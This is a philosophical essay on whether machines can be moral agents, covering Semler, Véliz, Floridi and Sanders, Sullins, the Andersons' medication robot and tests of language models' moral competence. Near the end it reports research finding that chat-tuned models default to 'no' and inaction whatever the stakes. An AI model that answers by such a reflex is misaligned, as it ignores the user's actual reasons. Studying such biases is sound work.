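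### Building a moral agent without consciousness

Semler imagines engineers asking philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent. The engineers can give the robot any capacity except consciousness. Semler goes through the capacities that moral agency seems to require and asks whether a robot without consciousness would have to lack any of them.

A moral agent must be able to act intentionally, so it needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs don't seem to involve any particular feeling. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, and takes her passport to Zurich because of it, but believing this doesn't feel like anything to her. Intending to do something mostly means having a plan. Desires are harder, because wanting something often does feel like something. But Thea may want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and want to write on it so that she can share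 what she knows, without feeling any longing for either. Semler favours a modern account, descended from Hume's, that defines a desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. So both she and Véliz can claim Hume's support. They agree that belief alone doesn't move anyone to act, but disagree about whether a desire has to be felt.

Kaitlyn and Thea are conscious, even if these particular states are unfelt. Semler infers that there could be a being with only unfelt states, but this doesn't automatically follow. Some banknotes are forgeries, but they could not all be, because a forgery has to be a copy of something genuine. An opponent might similarly say that Thea's unfelt desire counts as a desire only because she would feel frustrated if she never found a marker. Semler can use her account of desire to answer this objection, but the answer will only convince someone who already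 accepts that account.

The robot also needs moral concepts. You can know what sandpaper is without having touched it, as long as you know that it is rough. Pain looks like a harder case, because feeling it seems central to knowing what it is, but Semler points out that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use whenever we think about somebody else's. When your friend has toothache, you don't feel it, but you know that he wants it to stop and that it would be wrong to make it worse. The robot could know everything about pain except how it feels, and Semler thinks that would be enough for it to know its obligations. She makes the same point about grief in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), where she notes that someone who has never lost anybody still has the concept.

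In 2016 the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno argued that we can't fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. Like Michael Smith in his argument about the amoralist, he imagined a blind person who identifies colours with a device. In his view, she would not grasp why some colours seem cheerful and others calming, because that depends on how they look.

Semler replies that the woman may lack part of the concept of red, but so does everyone, since nobody has the whole of any concept. She can learn that blue calms people, and even what happens in the brain when it does. She might work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. In the same way, the robot could reason about what is wrong without feeling indignant. This seems right if having a concept means being able to use it well. Rodogno could still insist that the woman only knows facts about red, and that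 moral agents need first-hand experience of feelings such as indignation.

The robot must respond to moral reasons too. It could detect a man's pain from signs in his brain, or learn of it from someone else. But Véliz thinks that treating his pain as a reason involves feeling moved by it. Semler objects that she has confused how people usually respond to reasons with how anyone must. If we discovered that a judge had made a long series of careful moral decisions without feelings playing any part, we would hardly conclude that she had been ignoring moral reasons. Feelings can also lead people to act wrongly. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they don't become frightened or frustrated.

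### Six signs of understanding

The last capacity is moral understanding, for which Semler relies on Alison Hills's full list of six abilities. Suppose someone is standing on a woman's foot. The moral claim is that they should get off, and the explanation is that they are hurting her. Someone who understands why they should get off can:

1. follow the explanation when another person gives it;
2. give the explanation in their own words;
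3. conclude that they should get off, if they learn that they are hurting her;
4. draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, for example that they should stop leaning on a door because it is crushing a man's fingers;
5. say why they should get off her foot, if they know only that they should;
6. say why they should stop leaning on the door, if they know only that they should.

These are abilities to reason and explain, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires experience. Other philosophers think the list leaves something out. Aaltola would add affective empathy. Semler answers that an agent could take account of every morally relevant fact if it knew accurately what others felt, even if it shared none of their feelings. Paulina Sliwa thinks moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, and that our feelings help us to know it. In her view, people often have this knowledge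 without being able to explain themselves. But she allows there are other ways of getting it, and Semler's robot could use those.

Semler also gives examples of people who understand things they haven't experienced. A man can understand why it matters how his colleagues treat women, and saying that he can't would excuse him too easily for treating women badly. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but many people understand why it is wrong to hurt one. Experience of something milder doesn't always help. A woman who has been sad now and then may annoy a friend with depression by claiming to know how he feels.

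As Semler admits, everyone in these examples is conscious. Véliz says only that an agent needs *some* experience of pleasure and pain, and can work out the rest from that. The octopus fits her view quite well. We don't know how an octopus's pain feels, but we know what it is for something to hurt, and that may be why we mind the octopus being in pain. Semler replies that Véliz must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how knowing what a stubbed toe feels like could help anyone understand morality in general.

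### Caring, and being a "true" moral agent

A robot might understand all of this but have no inclination to act on it. Semler accepts that people's feelings often motivate them to do the right thing. But she thinks the claim that only feelings can motivate anyone comes close to psychological egoism, here meaning the view that everyone always acts for their own pleasure. Most philosophers reject that view. People sometimes help others just because it is right. The robot could likewise want others to be well off. It might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

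This answers the claim that people do good in order to feel good, but Véliz doesn't need that claim. She can say that caring consists partly in feelings, whatever caring aims at. A father who runs into the road after his child is frightened *for the child*, and his fear is a way of caring about her. He isn't running to get rid of an unpleasant feeling.

Some people will say that Semler has watered the concept down and that her robot would not be a *true* moral agent. She replies that it could act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it did, which is what she means by the term. Her critics might insist that only conscious intentional actions count as exercises of moral agency, but that would also exclude many things people do without attending to them, such as holding a door open out of habit. Semler also imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why what it did was wrong,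 and offers to compensate the victim. She finds it hard to see why it should escape responsibility just because it doesn't know how being harmed feels.

She concedes that this won't convince philosophers who put emotion at the centre of responsibility, as Strawson and Shoemaker do. On Shoemaker's scheme, her robot has a good claim to answerability, because it can weigh reasons and justify its choices. Its claim to accountability is weaker, at least if the victim's anger is a demand that the wrongdoer feel what it has done.

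### The robot on the woman's foot

Véliz gives the example of someone who asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. Suppose a robot without feelings is standing on her foot and moves away as soon as she asks. Véliz and Semler would describe this as follows.

| Question | Véliz | Semler |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot register that she says she is in pain? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it understand what her pain means? | No, it has never felt any | It could, with a third-person concept of pain |
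| Does her pain matter to it? | No, nothing does | It could, if the robot wants people not to suffer |
| Does it step off for a moral reason? | No | It could |
| Does it deserve any credit? | No | It could |

The last two answers depend on the two before them, so the disagreement must be about whether the robot can understand her pain or whether it can care about it.

A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them, rather than the robot, stepped on a stranger's foot, heard that it hurt, and moved away with an apology, we would not doubt that she had acted for a moral reason. Véliz could agree, because this person has been sad, frightened and embarrassed, and so has a sense of what it is for things to go badly. The robot's problem, then, is that nothing at all has ever felt good or bad to it, and so, according to Véliz, nothing can matter to it.

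They therefore disagree about whether a being that feels nothing can value anything. Semler can accept that an agent that valued nothing would have no moral reasons, since her own robot acts on a desire to help. But she denies that it must feel something to have that desire.

Neither Véliz nor Semler has settled the matter. Véliz describes very well what valuing is like for human beings, but that doesn't rule out a different kind of valuing. Semler's difficulty is that if a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, too many things may have desires. The delivery program has a penalty for injuries, which combines with its predictions to steer robots away from pedestrians, but few people would say that it *wants* pedestrians to be safe. Semler could require more, for example that the agent find new ways to keep them safe in unfamiliar situations, even when this hinders its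 other goals. If a machine did this for years, it would be harder to claim that it valued nothing. But a moral zombie would do it too, and Véliz would still say that nothing mattered to it, so better behaviour alone could not end their disagreement.

Semler claims only that a moral agent without consciousness is possible in principle, and says that none exists. In her thesis, which Véliz and Hills supervised, she argues that existing language models and reinforcement-learning systems lack the mental states that intentional action requires, and have only a minimal level of the moral competence that a moral agent needs. She and Véliz therefore agreed that the machines of the time were not moral agents. To judge a new machine, Véliz would ask whether it had feelings, which she suspects would require a body similar to ours, while Semler would ask whether it had beliefs, desires and moral understanding.

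Many philosophers think that only conscious beings can be wronged, so such an agent, if it existed, might not be a moral patient. The robot could then wrong the woman by refusing to get off her foot, even though she could not wrong it by stamping on its foot.

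## Can something without a mind be good or evil?

Véliz and Semler disagree about whether the robot on the woman's foot could act for a moral reason, but agree that it would have to do so to be a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders (2004) drop this requirement in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argue for a "mind-less morality", in which a moral agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility. On their view, a machine as incapable of grasping moral considerations as an infant could still be good or evil because of its conduct, so it would not be outside morality as a storm is.

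They therefore use "moral agent" in a much weaker sense than Semler does, to mean roughly anything that acts, learns from what happens, and can do good or harm.

### Choosing what to observe

How we describe a thing depends on which of its features we look at. Floridi and Sanders call the chosen set of features a level of abstraction. In *The Ethics of Information*, which restates the argument at length, Floridi (2013) gives the example of a building, which we can describe by its architecture, price, history or legal status. Which description is best depends on what we want it for.

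Something counts as an agent at a particular level if what we observe there passes three tests:

- **Interactivity:** the thing and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its own state without directly responding to anything outside it.
- **Adaptability:** its dealings with its surroundings can change the rules by which it changes state.

Floridi imagines watching various objects through a video camera for 30 seconds. A pendulum is autonomous, since it keeps changing position by itself, but it is neither interactive nor adaptable. A postbox is only interactive. A person has all three properties. A rock has none, but it would count as interactive if the camera could show long-term effects such as erosion.

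His best example is Menace, a device for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961. It consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which Menace might have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator makes Menace's move by taking a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator leaves out the beads taken during the game, which makes those moves less likely. If it draws, the operator puts back two beads of the same colour for each one taken, and if it wins, four. After enough games, Menace never loses.

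Floridi accepts three verdicts on Menace, each made at a different level of observation. Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and choose moves, but has no evidence that it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. Someone who also looks inside the boxes sees that the operator has followed the same instructions throughout and only the number of beads has changed. At this level Menace is not an agent, because the apparently new rule was an old rule applied to new contents.

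### From agent to moral agent

For Floridi, an agent is a moral agent if and only if it is capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. In his unusual theory of evil, everything that exists has at least a little value, and evil consists in damaging or impoverishing it. But his argument about machines works just as well if evil means ordinary harm.

Suppose we watch two figures, H and W, through a hospital's security system. Both record the patients' condition, make decisions about them, and change their methods according to which treatments have worked. H kills a patient, whereas W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program, but we can't tell which is which from what we observe. Floridi concludes that if we count one as a moral agent, we must also count the other as one.

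One could object that the security system leaves out whatever makes the difference, just as a photograph may not show whether a glass holds wine or vinegar. Floridi anticipates this objection and says that anyone who chooses a level of abstraction has to justify their purpose in choosing it. His own purpose is to identify where good and harm come from, including when an organisation or a program causes them and no individual intended them. For that purpose, what H and W think may not matter, though it would matter a great deal if we wanted to know whom to resent.

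### One night with a dosing program

Floridi and Sanders judge a moral agent by a threshold, which people set by choosing something to measure and deciding how far it may vary. According to their 2004 paper, an agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Floridi's example is an imaginary hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the air. It is good as long as the gap between the patients' actual and desired well-being stays within an agreed tolerance.

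In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a program controls a hospital patient's blood sugar by giving him insulin. His doctors want a level of 7 millimoles per litre and will accept any reading from 4 to 10. The program passes all three tests of agency because, over several weeks, the staff have seen it respond to readings, start doses without waiting for a new reading, and change its dosing as it learns how he reacts.

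| Time | Blood sugar | Distance from 7 | Within the tolerance of 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | 9.1 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Midnight | 6.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 a.m. | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| 6 a.m. | 5.8 | 1.2 | Yes |

The ward's chart shows a reading every six hours, so it omits the 3 a.m. reading. At the level of the chart, the program respected the threshold all night and is good. At the level of the sensor, which takes a reading every five minutes, it violated the threshold and is evil. An engineer who can read the code and all the stored settings finds that the program updated its doses by a fixed procedure, much as Menace's operator did. At the engineer's level it is not adaptable, so it isn't an agent and is neither good nor evil.

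Whether the program counts as good also depends on how many mistakes are tolerated. Floridi thinks it would be unrealistic to call an email filter bad because it misfiled a single message, and suggests allowing a fixed percentage of mistakes. If the patient's blood sugar was too low for half an hour, about six of the sensor's 288 daily readings, or 2 per cent, were out of range. A hospital that allowed 5 per cent would have to call the program good again.

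Some verdicts are still better than others. The patient's blood sugar was dangerously low at 3 a.m. whether or not the chart recorded it, so the chart is a poor level for judging how well the program looked after him. Similarly, safety is real even though a car can meet one safety standard and fail another. But we expect someone to explain which standard is relevant, and the three tests of agency don't provide that explanation.

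### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi considers four things that a machine might seem to lack. One is goals, but he answers that many programs already pursue them. Adding goals to the list of tests would not separate machines from people, because machines would pass that test too.

If the objection is that a mindless agent lacks intentions, he replies that these are "nice but unnecessary". We have no direct access to anyone's intentions, so he thinks we should judge agents by what we can observe. Whether an agent means to do good or harm becomes relevant later, when we ask if it is responsible. He adds that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would count even mindless zombies as moral agents, because zombies can make others better or worse off.

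This last claim is doubtful. *Is My Car Evil?* (2019), a review of theories that extend moral agency beyond human beings, lists consequentialism among the standard theories on which an artefact is *not* a moral agent. A consequentialist can say that a flood had terrible results without calling the flood an agent. The appeal to what we can observe can also fail to distinguish a deliberate act from an accident. On a security camera, the man who shoved the woman on the station steps might look exactly like a man who slipped on ice and fell against her. We would still want to know whether he shoved her or slipped, and we would look for other evidence.

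On freedom, Floridi says that the machines he has in mind are non-deterministic and could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. Johnson's answer to the first point was that unpredictability is not the freedom that morality needs. The second point is closer to what compatibilists say about people, but it assumes that the machine chooses. When the dosing program "chooses" 2 units of insulin, this may mean only that its calculation came to 2. Floridi would say that choosing, at his level, only means being interactive, autonomous and adaptable, but this is unlikely to convince anyone who doesn't already accept those three tests.

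### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi thinks that only the objection about responsibility is strong. He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a machine, such as a phone app. He answers by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is *accountable* for something morally good or bad if it is the source of it. To be *responsible* as well, it must have the right intentional states. Floridi holds that a moral agent need only be accountable.

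Floridi's use of "accountable" can be confusing, because Watson and Shoemaker call people accountable when others can fairly resent or punish them, which is close to what Floridi means by "responsible". *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the two notions sometimes overlap. Below, "the source" means accountable in Floridi's sense.

He gives examples of sources that are not responsible. People are grateful to a search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried climber, but for the dog the search is a game. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be the source of their deaths, but could be blamed only if it also had a mental life. Oedipus tried hard not to kill his father or marry his mother, but did both.

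Oedipus doesn't really belong with the others. He is an adult who can normally answer for what he does, but on these occasions he had an excuse, because he didn't know who his parents were. The dog, in Watson's terms, has an exemption. So the case of Oedipus shows that a moral agent may not be responsible for a particular act, but not that something that is *never* responsible for anything can be a moral agent.

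The dog is a better example, but it shows how low Floridi's standard for moral agency is, since he counts the dog as a moral agent while granting that it is only playing. Rowlands, by contrast, counts an animal as a moral subject only if moral considerations sometimes motivate it, as compassion may have motivated the elephant Grace.

Véliz rejects the separation. She argues that to call someone a moral agent is to say that they are a fit target for praise or blame. She also denies that autonomy in Floridi's sense is enough to make something an agent, because a tornado moves without human help and nobody considers it an agent.

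The tornado is not a fair counterexample to the whole theory, since tornadoes don't learn and would fail the test of adaptability. Her main point is harder to answer. Floridi says it is a "juridical fallacy" to reduce all moral guidance to questions of responsibility, and points out that parents judge and correct small children who are not yet responsible for what they do. Haksar's example of the two-year-old shows that parents do this, but they do it partly so that the child will become responsible, whereas a hospital that corrects its dosing program does not hope to make the program responsible.

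Floridi himself compares re-engineering a harmful machine to building higher banks along a river after a flood, which nobody would call punishing the river. But the river is not a moral agent, so what do we gain by calling the machine one? The best answer is probably that the machine learns. After an engineer blocks one way of doing harm, it may find another, so someone has to keep watching it. That is a good reason to have a special word for such machines, but the word need not be "moral".

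### What the designer can see

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) use levels of abstraction to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's, and imagine that a table controls what the program does. For the dosing program, one line of the table might specify how much insulin to give when blood sugar is above 10 and rising.

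If the program can't modify its table, the designer can see that every dose comes from a line somebody wrote, and can tell the program from a human moral agent even if a user can't. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. They then consider a program that can modify the whole table and has versions of learning and intentionality suited to machines. They argue that even if this program met Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, its designer would still have a strong moral responsibility for it.

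Floridi can accept the claim about responsibility, since he says that calling a machine a moral agent does not relieve its creator of responsibility. Like List, he compares a machine's makers to parents, but he thinks the parents of an adult criminal may bear some responsibility for how their child turned out. The disagreement is about whether the designer's view should override the user's. Floridi warns that if we deny moral agency to anything whose behaviour we can trace to its design, neuroscience may one day force us to deny it to ourselves.

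That is a fair warning against assuming that an explanation of how something works always rules out agency. But it is hard to reconcile with Floridi's account of Menace, which stops being an agent as soon as we look in the boxes. He also says that a level that hides the code is appropriate for users of commercial software, because they usually can't see it. If the maker of the dosing program published its code and settings, the hospital could adopt the engineer's level, at which the program is not an agent, although it would go on giving the patient exactly the same doses. Floridi can reply that agency was always relative to a level, but whether a person is a moral agent doesn't seem to depend on how much of their brain other people can inspect.

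### Whose standard is it?

The doctors set the dosing program's limit, and Floridi says that human beings must use ethical judgment to choose the tolerance. A critic can therefore object that a threshold measures only whether a machine does what people want.

Floridi's use of Menace makes this objection tempting. He imagines a company selling a computer game that relies on something like Menace, and says the program would behave unethically if it still lost after a reasonable number of practice games. Customers would win too easily, and the game might fail in the market. Most people would call such a program a poor product rather than an unethical one.

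Or suppose that a poisoner resets the dosing program's target to 2 and its tolerance to 1, so that it keeps the patient's blood sugar at a level that could kill him. The program now stays perfectly within its threshold. Floridi would not have to call it good, because the poisoner was not exercising ethical judgment and because Floridi's wider theory counts killing the patient as evil. But then the moral content comes from the theory and the people who apply it, since the program only keeps blood sugar within a set range.

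A well-meant limit on a machine can still cause harm. *How do we Develop Ethically Aware AI?* (Luthra, 2018) discusses the anti-alcohol lock, which prevents a car from starting unless the driver passes a breath test. A couple who have been drinking get into an argument that turns violent, and the woman tries to escape by car. The lock applies its alcohol limit correctly, so the car doesn't start and she is trapped with her attacker. Adding an observable for danger would help in this case, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

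In Floridi's defence, we also judge people by standards they didn't set. A thief can't escape blame by saying that other people made the rule against stealing. But the thief, unlike the dosing program, can understand the rule and argue with it. He might persuade us that taking a loaf to feed a starving child was not wrong, and we might then change the rule. The program can adapt its doses to keep within the doctors' limit, but it can't question whether the limit is right for this patient.

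### Machines that take account of ethics

Much of machine ethics aims to build machines that fall short of being moral agents but are more capable than the alcohol lock. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call this middle ground functional morality in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*. They rate machines separately on how far they can operate without human supervision and how sensitive they are to morally relevant facts.

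A gun with a childproof catch is low on both scales, independence and sensitivity to ethics. Its designers have thought about safety, but the gun doesn't detect or assess anything, and Wallach and Allen say that it has only "operational" morality. An autopilot has plenty of independence but little sensitivity to ethics, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has more sensitivity but little independence. As machines move up both scales, their designers can no longer foresee every situation, so the machines need some ability of their own to assess what is at stake and respond to it. This "functional" morality covers the wide range between the childproof catch and a full moral agent. Engineers can develop it without first settling whether machines could be conscious or free.

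Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, thinks some robots could be real moral agents even if they were not persons. He sets three conditions. The robot must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators. We must be unable to explain its behaviour without supposing that it intends, or is at least disposed, to help or harm. And its conduct must show that it understands its responsibility to another moral agent.

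These conditions are much more demanding than Floridi's. The dosing program may pass the first, but we can explain its doses without supposing that it intends to help the patient, and nothing it does suggests that it understands a duty to him. A robot nurse that skipped its scheduled recharging to stay with a frightened patient would be a better candidate. Sullins also holds that a robot meeting all three conditions would have moral rights as well as responsibilities, whereas Semler's unfeeling robot might be able to do wrong without being a moral patient.

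The condition about explanation has the same weakness that Grodzinsky and colleagues found in Floridi and Sanders. A visitor to the ward might be able to explain the nurse's behaviour only by saying that it wanted to comfort the patient, while an engineer might point to a line of code that ranks distress above battery level. Sullins could answer that an explanation in terms of code may be possible but too long to be useful, as List might say about explaining a company through its employees. This answer works better for complicated robots than for simple ones.

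In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä raise a different doubt about Sullins's view. They find it hard to understand what holding a robot responsible could mean in practice. They argue that controlling its actions and knowing what it is doing would not be enough to make a machine responsible, because it might still lack other things that responsibility seems to require, such as self-awareness or sensitivity to moral reasons.

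### The robot that reminds patients to take their pills

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built one of the best-known examples of functional morality. By 2010 they had programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind people to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot must decide whether to accept the refusal, remind the patient later, or notify a doctor.

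The Andersons borrowed their approach from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that we have several basic duties and that any of them can be outweighed by another. The robot's three duties are to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. It scores how far each possible action would satisfy or violate each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. A doctor tells it how much harm a missed dose could do, how much benefit the patient could lose, and how long each would take, so the scores change as the hours pass.

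Ross gave no formula for deciding between conflicting duties. The Andersons used a learning program to find one from cases where ethicists agreed on the right answer. In essence, the resulting principle was that a carer should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would *seriously* fail to do the patient good.

Suppose that one patient has refused a heart tablet and another a painkiller. With invented scores, the robot's choice between accepting the refusal and notifying a doctor might look like this:

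| Duty | Heart tablet, 2 hours late: accept | Heart tablet, 2 hours late: notify | Painkiller, 3 hours late: accept | Painkiller, 3 hours late: notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Respect autonomy | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four totals are zero, so the robot can't choose by adding up the scores and uses the principle instead. Accepting the patient's refusal of the heart tablet would violate the duty to prevent harm, even if only to a degree of 1, so the robot notifies the doctor. Accepting the refusal of the painkiller violates only the duty to do good, and not yet seriously, so the robot respects the patient's decision. If the patient is still refusing after six hours and the score for doing good has fallen to −2, the robot notifies the doctor.

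This clearly improves on a single threshold, because the robot takes account of patients' right to refuse treatment, while the dosing program only keeps one number within bounds. The robot's makers can also give the principle behind each decision, so a nurse who disagrees knows what to dispute. She might say that the painkiller's score was too mild for someone in agony, or that the patient was too confused for his refusal to count for much.

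People still supplied the duties, the scores and the agreed cases, so the objection about whose standard the robot follows applies here too. The Andersons have little reason to mind, because they want a machine that does the right thing and can justify it by an ethical principle. Susan Anderson has argued that a machine could do this without being morally responsible for its actions. Their robot is an artificial moral agent in that it makes moral decisions, but they don't need it to be one in the full sense. It can also handle very few situations, and its principle about refusals wouldn't help it respond if the patient fell and broke his hip.

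### "Evil" without ill will

The main advantage of these theories is that they let people act before they have found someone to blame. Floridi lists ways of dealing with a harmful program that parallel how societies treat human offenders. We can monitor and modify it, isolate it from other systems, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus software already offers similar choices for infected files. He also finds that most guidelines in a code of ethics for computing professionals, such as avoiding harm and respecting confidentiality, would make sense as requirements for programs. On the morning after the low reading, the hospital could withdraw the dosing program and leave the question of negligence for later.

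But the hospital may not need to call the program a moral agent to do this. Brey's term "moral factor" would work just as well, since he too wants to study how artefacts contribute to good and bad outcomes. He accepts that future robots may deliberate about morality in ways similar to humans, but expects that they will still lack important features of human agents.

Calling the program evil is harder to justify. In *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, Floridi and Sanders define an evil action as one that does, or could do, severe and unnecessary damage to the welfare of its victim, or "patient". Philosophers have traditionally distinguished moral evil, such as torture, from natural evil, such as earthquakes. Floridi and Sanders add artificial evil, which comes from artificial agents. In 1990 Susan Anderson, who later helped to build the reminder robot, had proposed that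 an evil action must be conscious, voluntary and wilful. Floridi and Sanders reject this definition in a footnote as too demanding, because it covers only moral evil.

But most people mean moral evil when they call a person or an act evil. The traditional phrase "natural evil" shows that the word can also mean terrible suffering, whatever its cause. People who use the phrase aren't accusing an earthquake of wrongdoing, and Floridi and Sanders don't intend to accuse the machine of it either.

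The threshold also makes agents evil too easily. In the paper on artificial evil, Floridi and Sanders treat actions as the primary bearers of evil and report the usual view that an agent is evil only if most of its actions or intentions are. In the 2004 paper, a single violation is enough. That rule may be sensible for a machine that gives people insulin, but it would make almost every adult who ever lived evil, and no one could be flawed without being evil.

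Suppose the program had worked properly that night, but a nurse who hated the patient had secretly given him extra insulin, and his blood sugar had fallen to the same 3.4. The harm would have been the same. Floridi and Sanders could say that the nurse and the faulty program were both sources of evil, but that only the nurse was responsible. Most people would say that only the nurse did something evil and that the program malfunctioned.

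## Does the conduct of today's language models change the answer?

A language model would do better than the Andersons' robot with a patient who has broken his hip. It would advise calling for help and not moving him, and it could discuss whether a confused man's refusal of painkillers should count. It could also explain what was wrong with the nurse's secret dose of insulin. Much of the philosophy of artificial moral agents dates from before machines could do any of this.

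A model that gives sound moral judgments for sound reasons has moral competence. It can grasp moral considerations, so it is not amoral in the way an infant is, but it might still be indifferent to them, like the man on the station steps. The conduct of actual models is evidence about whether they are competent and whether they are indifferent, though it is harder to interpret than it looks.

### Moral reasoning or a copy of it

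In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans could answer correctly only when he could see somebody who knew the answer. People tensed slightly while Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop at that cue.

In their 2026 *Nature* paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas and colleagues point out that a model's answer to a moral question can look the same whether it comes from moral reasoning or only imitates the answers of people who have reasoned. They call this the facsimile problem. *Moral evaluations*, a page of lecture notes from Stanford University, includes a photograph of Hans and his owner in its discussion of the problem.

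Models have far more to imitate than Hans did, because their training text includes the standard moral dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, explained the problem to UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, by distinguishing moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that allocates organs correctly in every textbook case because it has learned those cases may make serious mistakes with a patient whose case is different.

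One remedy is to write cases that resemble a familiar problem but call for a different answer. In the roadmap's example, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child, who would be the son's biological half-sibling. There may be reasons to hesitate, such as the effect on the child, but the donation doesn't involve incest. A model that objects on those grounds has probably matched a few words to the wrong pattern. The Stanford notes compare such cases to two chess positions that differ by a single pawn but require very different tactics.

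Testers can also change one detail of a case at a time. Suppose a man tells his wife that he is working late when he is really meeting a lover, and a model judges that he is wrong to lie. The tester might then make these changes:

| Change to the case or the question | Should the judgment change? |
|---|---|
| He is planning her surprise party | Yes |
| It happens on a Tuesday, not a Monday | No |
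| The model must choose A or B instead of answering freely | No |
| The question is "Is the lie acceptable?" instead of "Is the lie wrong?" | No, though "yes" should become "no" |

Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave different, and sometimes opposite, answers to the same questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short open answers. They also accept that cultures disagree about which details matter. Clever questions cannot remove that difficulty, so people in different places may need to write their own tests.

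A student on the Stanford course asked whether human beings could meet the same standard. Many would fail, since the wording of a question also sways people. A woman who changes her mind because someone has relabelled the options isn't responding to a moral reason, even if she can do so at other times. The tests seem fair to both people and models. They matter more for models because models have been trained on far more writing about the trolley problem than almost anyone has read, and may be repeating it.

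If a model passed the tests in the table, there would be a strong case that it had moral concepts and much of what reasons-responsiveness requires, namely noticing moral reasons and giving them appropriate weight. Passing would be no evidence about whether it felt anything, because Véliz's moral zombie, which feels nothing, would pass every test too.

### What the tests have found

The moral Turing test, an older test that Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2000, relies on people's impressions. A judge discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one written by a university student and the other by GPT-4. Half of the acts directly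 harmed someone, and the rest broke a social convention.

Participants who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy than students' explanations, and its advantage was greater for the harmful acts. When they learned that one explanation came from a computer, they identified it more often than chance, possibly because it was better. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that professional philosophers would have been harder to beat. But even if GPT-4 had beaten philosophers, the ratings would have measured only its performance, just as audiences' approval of Hans's sums measured only his.

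Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested the consistency of several models by giving them and a representative sample of 285 Americans 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models chose more altruistically than people did. In those that set a moral rule against the better overall result, the models had a stronger preference than people for doing nothing. A second study, with 474 people, changed the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant holding back. Most of the models leaned towards "no" in both versions, but people did not. A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas from the discussion site Reddit.

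The preference for inaction might be a moral view, since many philosophers think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, but the preference for "no" can't be. A model might answer no when a doctor asks whether she should warn a patient's partner about an infection, and also answer no if she asks instead whether she should keep quiet. In that case, the model isn't responding to her reasons for warning the partner or for keeping the confidence. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases, so developers had apparently made the models cautious in a way that had little to do with what was at stake.

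*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* reports a similar result for dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Very small changes to the labels in the question altered the models' apparent preferences. The models included Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

Even consistent verdicts would not reveal a model's reasons. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers on evaluating models' moral competence and finds that they focus too much on whether a model reaches the same verdict as people do. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) tries to test the reasoning itself, using a benchmark that divides it into two steps. A model must first work out what an abstract value, such as loyalty, requires in a particular situation, and then judge whether the likely consequences of each possible action fit that requirement.

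Galatolo and colleagues tested openly released language models and found large differences between them and a general weakness in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible conclusion when the premises don't settle the matter. A nurse needs this kind of reasoning if she discovers that a friend on the ward has been making dangerous mistakes. Loyalty might require her to speak to the friend first, but it might not, because the patients also depend on her. Neither answer follows logically from "be loyal". The models' weakness counts against their having full moral understanding, in Hills's sense of being able to explain a judgment and extend it to new cases. It is irrelevant to whether they could be blamed. Galatolo and colleagues also say that good moral advice need not come from an ethical agent, because the validity of reasoning doesn't depend on its source.

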